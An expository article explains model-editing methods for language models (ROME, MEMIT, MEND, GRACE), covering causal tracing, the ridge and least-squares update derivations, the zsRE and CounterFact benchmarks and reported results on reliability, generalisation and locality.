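# Batch and lifelong model editing for language models: how ROME, MALMEN, GRACE and their successors scale, and where edits fail to generalise

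## What is a model edit, and how is it judged?

Model editing changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Whatever it can recall about the world is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model's facts can become outdated. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) gives the example of the question "What sports team does Messi play for?" A model trained before 2023 will probably answer Paris Saint-Germain, although the footballer moved to Inter Miami that year. An edit is a request to change such an answer, and consists of a prompt paired with the new answer the model should give.

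The thorough fix would be to correct the training text and retrain the model, but that is impractical for a single fact about a footballer. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) describes large networks as static once deployed and hard to change without expensive full retraining. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same difficulty.

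Fine-tuning takes far less compute, because it continues training for only a few steps on the corrected example alone. It nearly always fixes the answer to that exact prompt. However, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit, so the new answer fails to carry over to rewordings and answers to unrelated questions change. Mixing in the original training data protects the unrelated answers better, but it requires keeping that data, and the edit still generalises poorly.

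In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on one invented fact at a time. The model then rated the new answer above the old one in every case. But on questions about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it favoured the right answer only 10.3% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit. When they limited how far any single weight could move, that figure was 78.6%, but success on reworded prompts fell from 96.6% to 47.9%. These are crude recipes and better ones may exist, but every editing method has to make the new fact hold across rewordings without changing answers about neighbouring subjects.

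### Layers, keys and values

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector, its hidden state, which passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer *l* adds two contributions to the state:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the top layer, the model turns the last token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

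Most editing methods change the feed-forward block, which has two linear layers with a simple non-linear function σ between them. Leaving out a normalising step, its output for an input h is m = W₂ σ(W₁h). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) note that these blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and propose interpreting them as a memory. In this interpretation, each row of W₁ detects a pattern, and when the input matches it, the block adds a corresponding vector from W₂ to its output.

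To test this, they sampled 160 detectors from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every detector, such as military bases or television shows. The evidence on the output side is weaker. Even in the upper layers, the token that a stored vector favoured most matched the actual next token only about 3.5% of the time, though chance would give 0.0004%. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still builds on this interpretation.

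Editors use a coarser version, which Meng, Bau and colleagues adopted for their editor ROME, that treats a whole linear layer as one store. The vector k that enters the layer is the key, and the vector v = Wk that comes out is the value. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) On this view, a vector standing for Messi enters a matrix W somewhere in the model, and a vector that leads towards "Paris Saint-Germain" comes out. An edit adds a shift S to the matrix so that (W + S)k leads towards "Inter Miami" while other keys return almost the same values as before. The network may not really store facts this neatly, but the picture only has to work well enough to compute edits with.

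Training minimises a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and fine-tuning moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. For a linear layer and a single token, the gradient is gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. MEND, an editor by Mitchell and colleagues, makes use of the fact that these two vectors describe the whole gradient matrix.

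The same form explains much of fine-tuning's spillover. One gradient step of size η changes the matrix by −ηgkᵀ, so it changes the output for any other key k′ by −ηg(k·k′). The more another player's key overlaps with Messi's, the further that player's value moves in the same direction.

### Least squares with a ridge penalty

Suppose that an editor has worked out, for each of many keys, how the layer's output ought to change. Let the keys be the columns of a matrix K and the wanted changes the columns of a matrix D. The editor now needs one shift S for which SK comes close to D. Least squares picks the S with the smallest total squared error, and a ridge penalty adds a charge for making S large:

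minimise ‖SK − D‖² + λ‖S‖², which gives S = DKᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. (The solution comes from setting the derivative to zero, which gives (SK − D)Kᵀ + λS = 0, and solving for S.) Without the penalty, the inverse does not exist when the keys do not span the space, so Tan and colleagues include the penalty in their editor MALMEN. A larger λ makes the disturbance smaller but the edits less exact.

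With a single key k and a wanted change d, the formula reduces to S = dkᵀ/(‖k‖² + λ). The output for k changes by nearly d, and the output for another key k′ changes by a fraction of d proportional to k·k′, much as with a gradient step. So a plain ridge penalty keeps the shift small but does not specifically protect facts outside K. In MEMIT, Meng and colleagues replace λI with a matrix estimated from the keys of ordinary text, which penalises shifts most in the directions that the layer's existing contents use most.

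### One edit, a batch, or a sequence

Mazzia and colleagues distinguish editing settings by how edits are applied. Single editing makes one change to the original model. Batch editing makes many changes in one update. In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, each update starts from the model produced by the previous update and may contain one new edit or a small batch.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Editing Large Language Models* that testers by default make one edit, question the model, undo the edit and move on to the next record. A single-edit score over 10,000 records therefore describes 10,000 models with one edit each, and doesn't show how one model would perform after 10,000 edits. Sequential results can also be ambiguous, because a tester can check each edit straight after making it or wait until the end of the sequence. Only checking at the end shows whether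 early edits survived the later ones.

The usual definitions also rule out conflicting requests, meaning two edits with the same subject and relation but different answers. This is sensible within a batch, since Messi cannot play for two clubs at once, but less realistic over a long sequence of edits. Messi may change clubs again, and a deployed model would then need an edit that overrides an earlier one.

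Methods also differ in where they put the edit. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by whether they modify the model's parameters or preserve them. Weight editors change the existing weights. ROME and MEMIT compute the change directly, while MEND and MALMEN train a hypernetwork, a second network that produces the weight changes. Memory editors such as GRACE and SERAC leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits in an added component that the system uses at run time.

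A weight editor returns a model that is the same size and runs the same way, but each edit changes a matrix that also stores other information. A memory editor can remove an edit by deleting an entry, but it needs a rule for deciding when an entry applies, and its store grows as edits accumulate.

### Four measures

A good edit changes the answers that ought to change and no others. Four measures cover different parts of this requirement, and each is normally a percentage of test questions. The Messi edit provides an example question for each measure.

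| Measure | Question to the edited model | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What sports team does Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
| Generalisation | Which club is Lionel Messi under contract with? | Inter Miami |
| Locality | In which city was Messi born? | Whatever the model answered before the edit |
| Portability | In which league does Messi's club play? | Major League Soccer |

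Messi was born in Rosario, and Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer, as Observador's *Lionel Messi renova com Inter Miami até 2028* (2025) confirms. But locality, as Yao and colleagues define it, requires an edit to preserve the model's answers to unrelated questions, even when those answers are wrong. If the model gave Messi's birthplace as Buenos Aires before the edit, it should still do so afterwards.

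Some papers call reliability "efficacy" or "edit success", and locality "specificity". Mitchell and colleagues use "edit success" for an average over the original prompt and its rewordings, so two figures with that label may not measure the same thing.

Papers differ most in what they measure as locality. Mitchell and colleagues compare the full probability distributions before and after the edit, whereas some tests record only accuracy on unrelated facts. That accuracy means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. In one test by Meng and colleagues, GPT-J scored 26.6% on unrelated facts after 10,000 MEMIT edits, compared with 27.0% before editing.

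Portability came later than the other three and fits awkwardly with them. The standard definition of an edit divides all prompts into those inside its scope, which should get the new answer, and those outside it, which should get the old one. The question about the league belongs to neither group, because its answer should change, but not to "Inter Miami". Yao and colleagues introduced portability to cover such cases and tested questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation, or need one further step of reasoning.

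The boundaries between these criteria are not settled. Tan and colleagues count a reversed question as equivalent to the original (asking which country has Beijing as its capital, instead of asking for China's capital), which would put it under generalisation. Some reversed questions, such as "Who plays for Inter Miami?", have many right answers, so Yao and colleagues kept to relations such as marriage, where the reversed question has only one.

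A portability question is also fair only if the model already contains the other fact in the chain. A model that never learned which league Inter Miami plays in would fail the question in the table no matter how good the edit was. Yao and colleagues therefore filtered out linked facts that the unedited model could not supply.

Each measure tells us little on its own. A model that replied "Inter Miami" to everything would have perfect reliability and generalisation, and an unedited model would have perfect locality. The ROME and MEMIT papers therefore report the harmonic mean of reliability, generalisation and locality, which a single low score lowers sharply. The fine-tuned GPT-J described earlier scored 100%, 96.6% and 10.3%, which gives an ordinary average of 69% but a harmonic mean of 25.5%. This summary score usually excludes portability, which can differ sharply from the other measures.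 In *InComeS* (2025), plain fine-tuning had a very high edit success rate, but its portability was not similarly high.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the test questions come from two widely adopted benchmarks, zsRE and CounterFact. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) still uses zsRE and a version of CounterFact.

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as something else. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted to train systems that pull facts out of text. They paid crowd workers to write question templates for relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?" are two templates for the same relation. After checking, they had 1,192 templates for 120 relations, and filling in the names yielded more than 30 million examples.

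Later researchers adapted the collection for editing. Each record holds a question with its target answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question with its answer. In one record, the question is when the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service (1958). The rewording is the clumsy "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", and the unrelated question is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia. The rewordings come from translating each question into another language and back (back-translation), which often changes only a few words.

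The version of zsRE used to test ROME and MEMIT has true target answers, so a model may give some of them before any edit. Unedited GPT-J answered 26.4% of 10,000 zsRE prompts correctly.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact alongside ROME as a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a false fact that the model initially gives a low probability, so a high score is unlikely to come from what the model had already learned. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings of the request and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations that really are headquartered in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. It also includes openings for free text, for example about restaurants near the university's headquarters, to test whether the new location appears without being asked for and whether the model still writes fluently.

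An editor's locality score depends heavily on the choice of test prompts. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered its accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but cut its score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts from 78.1% to 40.4%. Random questions, such as one about an Australian strike, are too far from the edited fact to reveal the damage, so a high locality score on zsRE is weak evidence that an editor is precise.

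CounterFact is more lenient than zsRE in another respect, because its main scores compare only two probabilities. The Gazi edit succeeds if the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even if its most likely answer is Istanbul. zsRE requires the target to be the model's top prediction, but many tests give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts each token, which is easier than generating the whole answer itself.

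## How does ROME write one fact into a weight matrix?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits a model by adding a rank-one matrix, which is a column vector times a row vector, to W₂, the weight matrix of the second linear layer in one feed-forward block. Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to test an idea about where GPT models store facts, and say they did not intend it as a practical way to make edits in bulk. Later weight editors such as MEMIT still start from its algebra. An edit involves choosing a layer, computing a key for the subject, finding a value that produces the new answer, and changing W₂ so that it maps the key to the value.

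### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same prompt. For example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" should be completed with "Seattle". The clean run records every hidden state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The last run keeps the noise but restores one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state must have carried information about the fact.

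"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a state in the top layers at the end of the prompt raised this probability a good deal, as expected, because the model is about to output its answer there. But restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle") also had strong effects. Restoring that one state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

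Meng and colleagues also restored the attention and feed-forward contributions to the hidden state separately. Restoring one layer's contribution did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions only 1.6. They therefore proposed that middle feed-forward blocks add the subject's properties to the hidden state at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They placed ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL at layer 18, near the centre of the feed-forward effect.

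Not every fact fits this pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". The method also depends on the amount of noise. Meng and colleagues used three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, and found that much weaker noise made the effects too small to read. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the type of corruption and the measure of recovery can change which components look important. By the time of *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), researchers rarely used noise for this purpose, partly because a model can sometimes recover the right answer despite it.

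### The key and the new value

ROME's key is the vector that enters W₂ at the subject's last token. Tokens in a GPT model cannot attend to later tokens, so the words after the subject cannot affect this vector. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" give the same key. The key therefore identifies the subject, and the value has to supply both the new location and whatever else this layer normally contributes about the Space Needle.

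Words before the subject do affect the key. To get one that works in many contexts, ROME averages over N short random texts xⱼ, which the model itself generates, each followed by the subject s:

k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

The published settings use twenty such prefixes, ten of them five tokens long and ten of them ten tokens long.

To find the value, ROME keeps the weights fixed and replaces the block's output at the subject's last token with a vector z, which it adjusts by gradient descent to minimise a loss with two parts. The first is the usual loss for the new answer, say "Paris", averaged over prompts that start with the random prefixes. The second penalises any change in the model's next-word predictions for the prompt "The Space Needle is a", measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution has moved from another). The search takes at most 20 steps, and the final z becomes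 v.

The penalty is there because editing one property of a subject can change what kind of thing the model treats it as. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. After they used fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote about the island's "campus". ROME reduces essence drift but doesn't eliminate it. When they used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

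### Fitting the pair into the matrix

ROME now needs a matrix W′ that returns v for k and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys the layer already handles and the columns of V their values, and write C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ. The edit is then a least-squares problem with one exact condition:

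minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

A vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each output of the layer, brings the condition into the quantity to minimise:

½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k − v)

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives W′C − VKᵀ = Λkᵀ. Replacing VKᵀ by WC leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v now fixes Λ. Multiplying both sides by k gives v = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk, and therefore

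Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the gap between the wanted output and the present one, and the denominator is a single number. The ridge formula in the previous section came close to the requested output, whereas this one reaches it exactly. For any other key k′, the output moves by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If C were the identity, the spillover would depend on the plain overlap k·k′, as it does for a gradient step. C⁻¹ reweights that overlap, giving less weight to directions that are common among existing keys. Of all the changes to W that send k to v, ROME's update causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the keys in K. This holds even if W is not a perfect least-squares fit, as the derivation assumed at the start.

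The full set of keys a layer handles is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, taken from every kind of token in a sample of Wikipedia articles and not only from names. An average over these keys is enough, because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update. C therefore protects the directions that ordinary text uses most. It doesn't record particular facts, and it gives little protection to facts about a rarely mentioned building whose key is close to the Space Needle's.

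A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the effect. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the layer returns its input unchanged, and let C = diag(4, 1), as if ordinary text had used the key (1, 0) four times for each use of (0, 1). The edit has k = (1, 1) and v = (1, 3). The present output is Wk = (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2). Then:

- C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
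- Λ = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)
- Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]]

The edited matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), as requested. The output for the common key (1, 0) changes by 0.4 and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 1.6. If C were the identity, the update would be [[0, 0], [1, 1]] and both outputs would change by 1. If we weight each squared change by how often its key occurs, the total is 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2 with the real C and 4 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 5 with the identity. ROME gets the lower total by changing the output for the rare key more than the output for the common key.

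### The original results

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning and with MEND, the hypernetwork editor. The table gives their results, in percent, for single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records and 10,000 zsRE records. "Capped" fine-tuning limits how far any weight can move, and "MEND, retrained" uses a hypernetwork they trained on records from the same benchmark.

| Editor | CounterFact: reliability | generalisation | locality | zsRE: reliability | generalisation | locality |
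|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 |
| MEND, retrained | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

On zsRE, Meng and colleagues found ROME competitive, but the retrained MEND generalised better. The differences between editors were much clearer on CounterFact, where only ROME carried the edit over to rewordings while leaving neighbouring subjects mostly unchanged. ROME did slightly better on GPT-J, with 99.9% reliability, 99.1% generalisation and 78.9% locality, compared with 83.0% locality for the unedited model.

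These were strong results for 2022, but they come from small models with one edit each, and CounterFact's scoring is lenient. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with capped fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris does not add it to the model's answers about landmarks in Paris, which would take another edit. Questions that need a further step of reasoning are even harder.

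The random prefixes improve generalisation slightly. On GPT-2 XL, computing the key without them lowered ROME's combined CounterFact score from 89.2 to 86.1, while longer or more numerous prefixes made almost no difference. The combined score does not isolate generalisation, but Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, measured it separately over 5,000 single edits to GPT-J. Generalisation was 99.1% with keys averaged over prefixes and 97.0% with keys from the bare prompt, while reliability was marginally lower with averaging (99.7% against 99.9%). They ran the comparison because the original ROME code mixed the two kinds of key in one formula. They attribute disabling edits, which suddenly break the model, to this error, and their version, r-ROME, corrects it.

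CounterFact's rewordings put unrelated text before the question and keep the subject's name unchanged, so averaging the key over random prefixes suits this test well. It is less clear that the prefixes would help with a question that refers to the subject differently.

### Does tracing find the best layer?

Meng and colleagues offered ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. They tried edits at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and found that edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, which agrees with the tracing results. But both results are averages over many facts, and two averages can peak in the same place even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

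Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether edits work better at layers where the tracing effect is strong, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five feed-forward layers at a time. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time, starting from the original weights each time. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

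Stronger tracing effects did not predict greater edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers ROME and MEMIT edit, yet editing the usual layers could still change the answer.

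Much of the 94.7% probably comes from edits failing at layer 28, the last one tested. ROME scored above 96% on average at every other tested layer, so there was little difference between those layers to explain. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test because they leave more room for variation. For those scores, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 points, which is more than 0.1 but still far too little to choose a layer by.

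Hase and colleagues also got similar results on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. Information may build up over many layers, so that any edit would hit a layer which stores at least part of the fact. To check whether this explained the finding, they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and found that tracing added 0.2 points.

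Another possibility is that writing a new fact is a different task from finding an old one. To test this, Hase and colleagues tried editing tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing the original fact or strengthening it. In the closest task, which almost matches tracing, the editor had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 points to the explained variance in edit success, and that maximum came from the closest task.

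### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Since later layers only receive the summed hidden state, a large enough vector from one layer might override what several others contributed. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. Both papers cite a study by Zhao and colleagues of BERT, an earlier language model, but Meng and colleagues take it to show that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues take it to show that swapping them arbitrarily does great damage. Both could be right if the damage depends on which layers are swapped.

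*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more specific mechanism, and demonstrates it with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third. Suppose we take the direction that combines the first two units equally, and replace the network's value along it with the value from a run on another input, x′. The second unit, which the network doesn't normally use, becomes (x′ − x)/2, and this changes the output to x′, exactly as intended.

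Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small, a real model. When it had to predict which of two people receives an object, replacing all the activations of one feed-forward layer did not shift it towards the wrong name, but replacing them along a single well-chosen direction removed 46.7% of its preference for the right one. This kind of replacement is closely related to a rank-one edit, so ROME may sometimes work the same way, supplying the answer through a direction that the layer does not normally use. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

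### What remains of the case for ROME

The derivation of the update does not use causal tracing, and it holds for any linear layer with a key and a wanted value. Results from actual edits also support the choice of token and of feed-forward blocks. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME does better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, though they would also want this checked fact by fact. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned attention weights in a late layer to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL repeated the new location on the original prompt but still connected the tower with Paris when asked what it was. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives a reason to expect such trouble with attention. Its output at one token mixes in information from other tokens, which makes a change there hard to confine to one subject.

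The layer still matters, but the best one seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used trial edits with r-ROME to find the best layer for each fact, then compared the results with using one fixed layer for all facts. In GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer had a reliability of 99.9% on zsRE, against 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, which has longer prompts, at 82.6% against 89.0%. The layer chosen by tracing reached only 68.9% on WikiBio.

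Tracing can still serve as a rough guide, since Datta and colleagues found that it beat choosing a layer at random. Their method did better in most of their comparisons and needs no trial edits. For each layer, it measures how closely the gradient for the old answer lines up with the gradient for the new one, adds this up over a sample of facts, and picks the layer with the highest total. On CounterFact, its advantage over tracing was small, with a reliability of 95.9% against 94.2%.

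How well tracing predicts edit success on average also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with trial edits in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working at layers whose tracing effects had faded. The result for a single fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence used.

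Some editing methods still choose their layers this way. *Moir* (2026) traces 100 CounterFact prompts in each model and edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. Averaging over prompts should reduce the variation between sentences, but it cannot correct for a model like Dream. Trial edits on a sample of facts are slower, but they measure edit success directly. Datta and colleagues found that a layer chosen on a tenth of a dataset worked nearly as well on the remaining facts as the best layer for those facts.

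## How does MEMIT insert thousands of facts at once?

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) inserts a batch of facts with one calculation per edited layer. It takes its keys at the subject's last token, as ROME does, but it does not require every edit to reach its target value exactly, and it spreads the changes across several layers.

### From an exact constraint to a least-squares fit

ROME requires the edited matrix to satisfy W′k = v for its one new pair. Thousands of such requirements would probably conflict or badly damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes. Meng and colleagues therefore let new facts miss their targets slightly, and minimise those misses together with the errors on old facts. Let the columns of K₀ and V₀ be the old keys and values, and the columns of K and V the new ones. The problem is then

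minimise ‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K − V‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

As with ROME, suppose that the original matrix W is already the least-squares fit to the old pairs, so that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Writing W′ = W + Δ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, and subtracting the old equation from the new one, leaves

Δ(C₀ + KKᵀ) = (V − WK)Kᵀ

The matrix V − WK is the residual R. It has one column per edit, which holds the gap between the wanted output and the present one. Hence

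Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

This is the ridge formula again, with C₀ in place of λI. The old values V₀ have dropped out, so they don't need to be known. Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ as for ROME but multiply it by λ, which in effect sets how many old keys are weighed against the new ones. They use 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising λ improved locality and fluency but lowered reliability and generalisation, and the combined score peaked at around 10,000.

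Estimating C₀ is slow. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, estimate that the original procedure takes about 44 million tokens per edited layer, or 36 hours for GPT-J on one GPU. Most of this computation seems unnecessary. In GPT-J, about 32,000 tokens (twice the number of entries in a key) gave nearly identical editing results, although Llama 2 7B needed more.

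For a single edit, MEMIT's formula gives ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. *MetaKE* (2026) derives the matching expression for a batch. When a key points in directions that are rare in ordinary text, s is large, so the factor is near 1 and the edit comes close to its target. In the two-input example used for ROME, with C₀ = diag(4, 1) and k = (1, 1), s is 1.25 and the factor is 0.56. The output for k moves from (1, 1) to about (1, 2.1), short of the requested (1, 3). The unwanted changes shrink by the same factor, from 0.4 to 0.22 for the common key and from 1.6 to 0.89 for the rare one.

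### Spreading the residual over several layers

MEMIT's targets are hidden states rather than the outputs of a single block. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z that makes the model give the new answer when z replaces h, the hidden state at the subject's last token in the highest edited layer, L. Since h is a running sum of what the layers up to L have added, several feed-forward blocks can each contribute part of the change from h to z.

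MEMIT then works upwards through the edited layers. At layer l it asks for a change of

r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

and computes Δ for that layer from the formula above. In GPT-J the edited layers are 3 to 8. Layer 3 therefore takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all of the remainder. If every layer delivered its full share, each would contribute a sixth of the change. Editing one layer alters the keys and hidden states above it, so MEMIT reruns the model after each update, which also lets later layers make up for earlier shortfalls.

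Meng and colleagues spread the change across several layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In their tests, editing more layers improved reliability, generalisation and locality, while editing late layers or attention weights worked considerably worse.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the even split in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. For 200 CounterFact facts, they added each layer's share of the residual directly to that layer's output, without changing any weights. This raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1 at the last edited layer but by less than 0.1 at the first. When they instead computed a separate residual for each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every edited layer.

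This test is somewhat unfair, since a sixth of a residual is not meant to convey a fact on its own. A better argument against the even split is that the separately computed vectors also point in different directions from the shared one, and the difference grows in layers further below L. MEMIT changes only the residual's size from layer to layer. Li and colleagues propose BLUE, which edits just the first and last of the chosen layers and computes a residual for each. It improved on the original methods by 35.6% on average, though the tests applied many batches in sequence.

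### Ten thousand edits in one update

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They compared it with fine-tuning one layer using weight decay (a penalty on large weights), MEND given all the edits together, and ROME applied to one fact after another. The table shows the results for 10,000 edits. All scores are percentages except fluency, which falls when generated text becomes repetitive.

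| Model and editor | zsRE: reliability | generalisation | locality | CounterFact: reliability | generalisation | locality | fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
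| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | – | – | – | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620 |
| MEMIT | – | – | – | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606 |

MEMIT is the only editor here that inserted the facts and left a usable model. Fine-tuning has the highest reliability on CounterFact, but the model can no longer write normal text. MEND has high locality on CounterFact only because it changed almost nothing. ROME's three scores of about 50% on CounterFact are what chance would give, since the benchmark compares just two probabilities. Its locality of 0.9% on zsRE confirms that the model has stopped working.

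ROME did well up to 10 edits and degraded from 32 onwards. With few edits, it generalised better than MEMIT but had slightly lower locality, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint. ROME fails at 10,000 edits because it makes them one after another, and MEMIT can also break a model when it applies many small batches in sequence.

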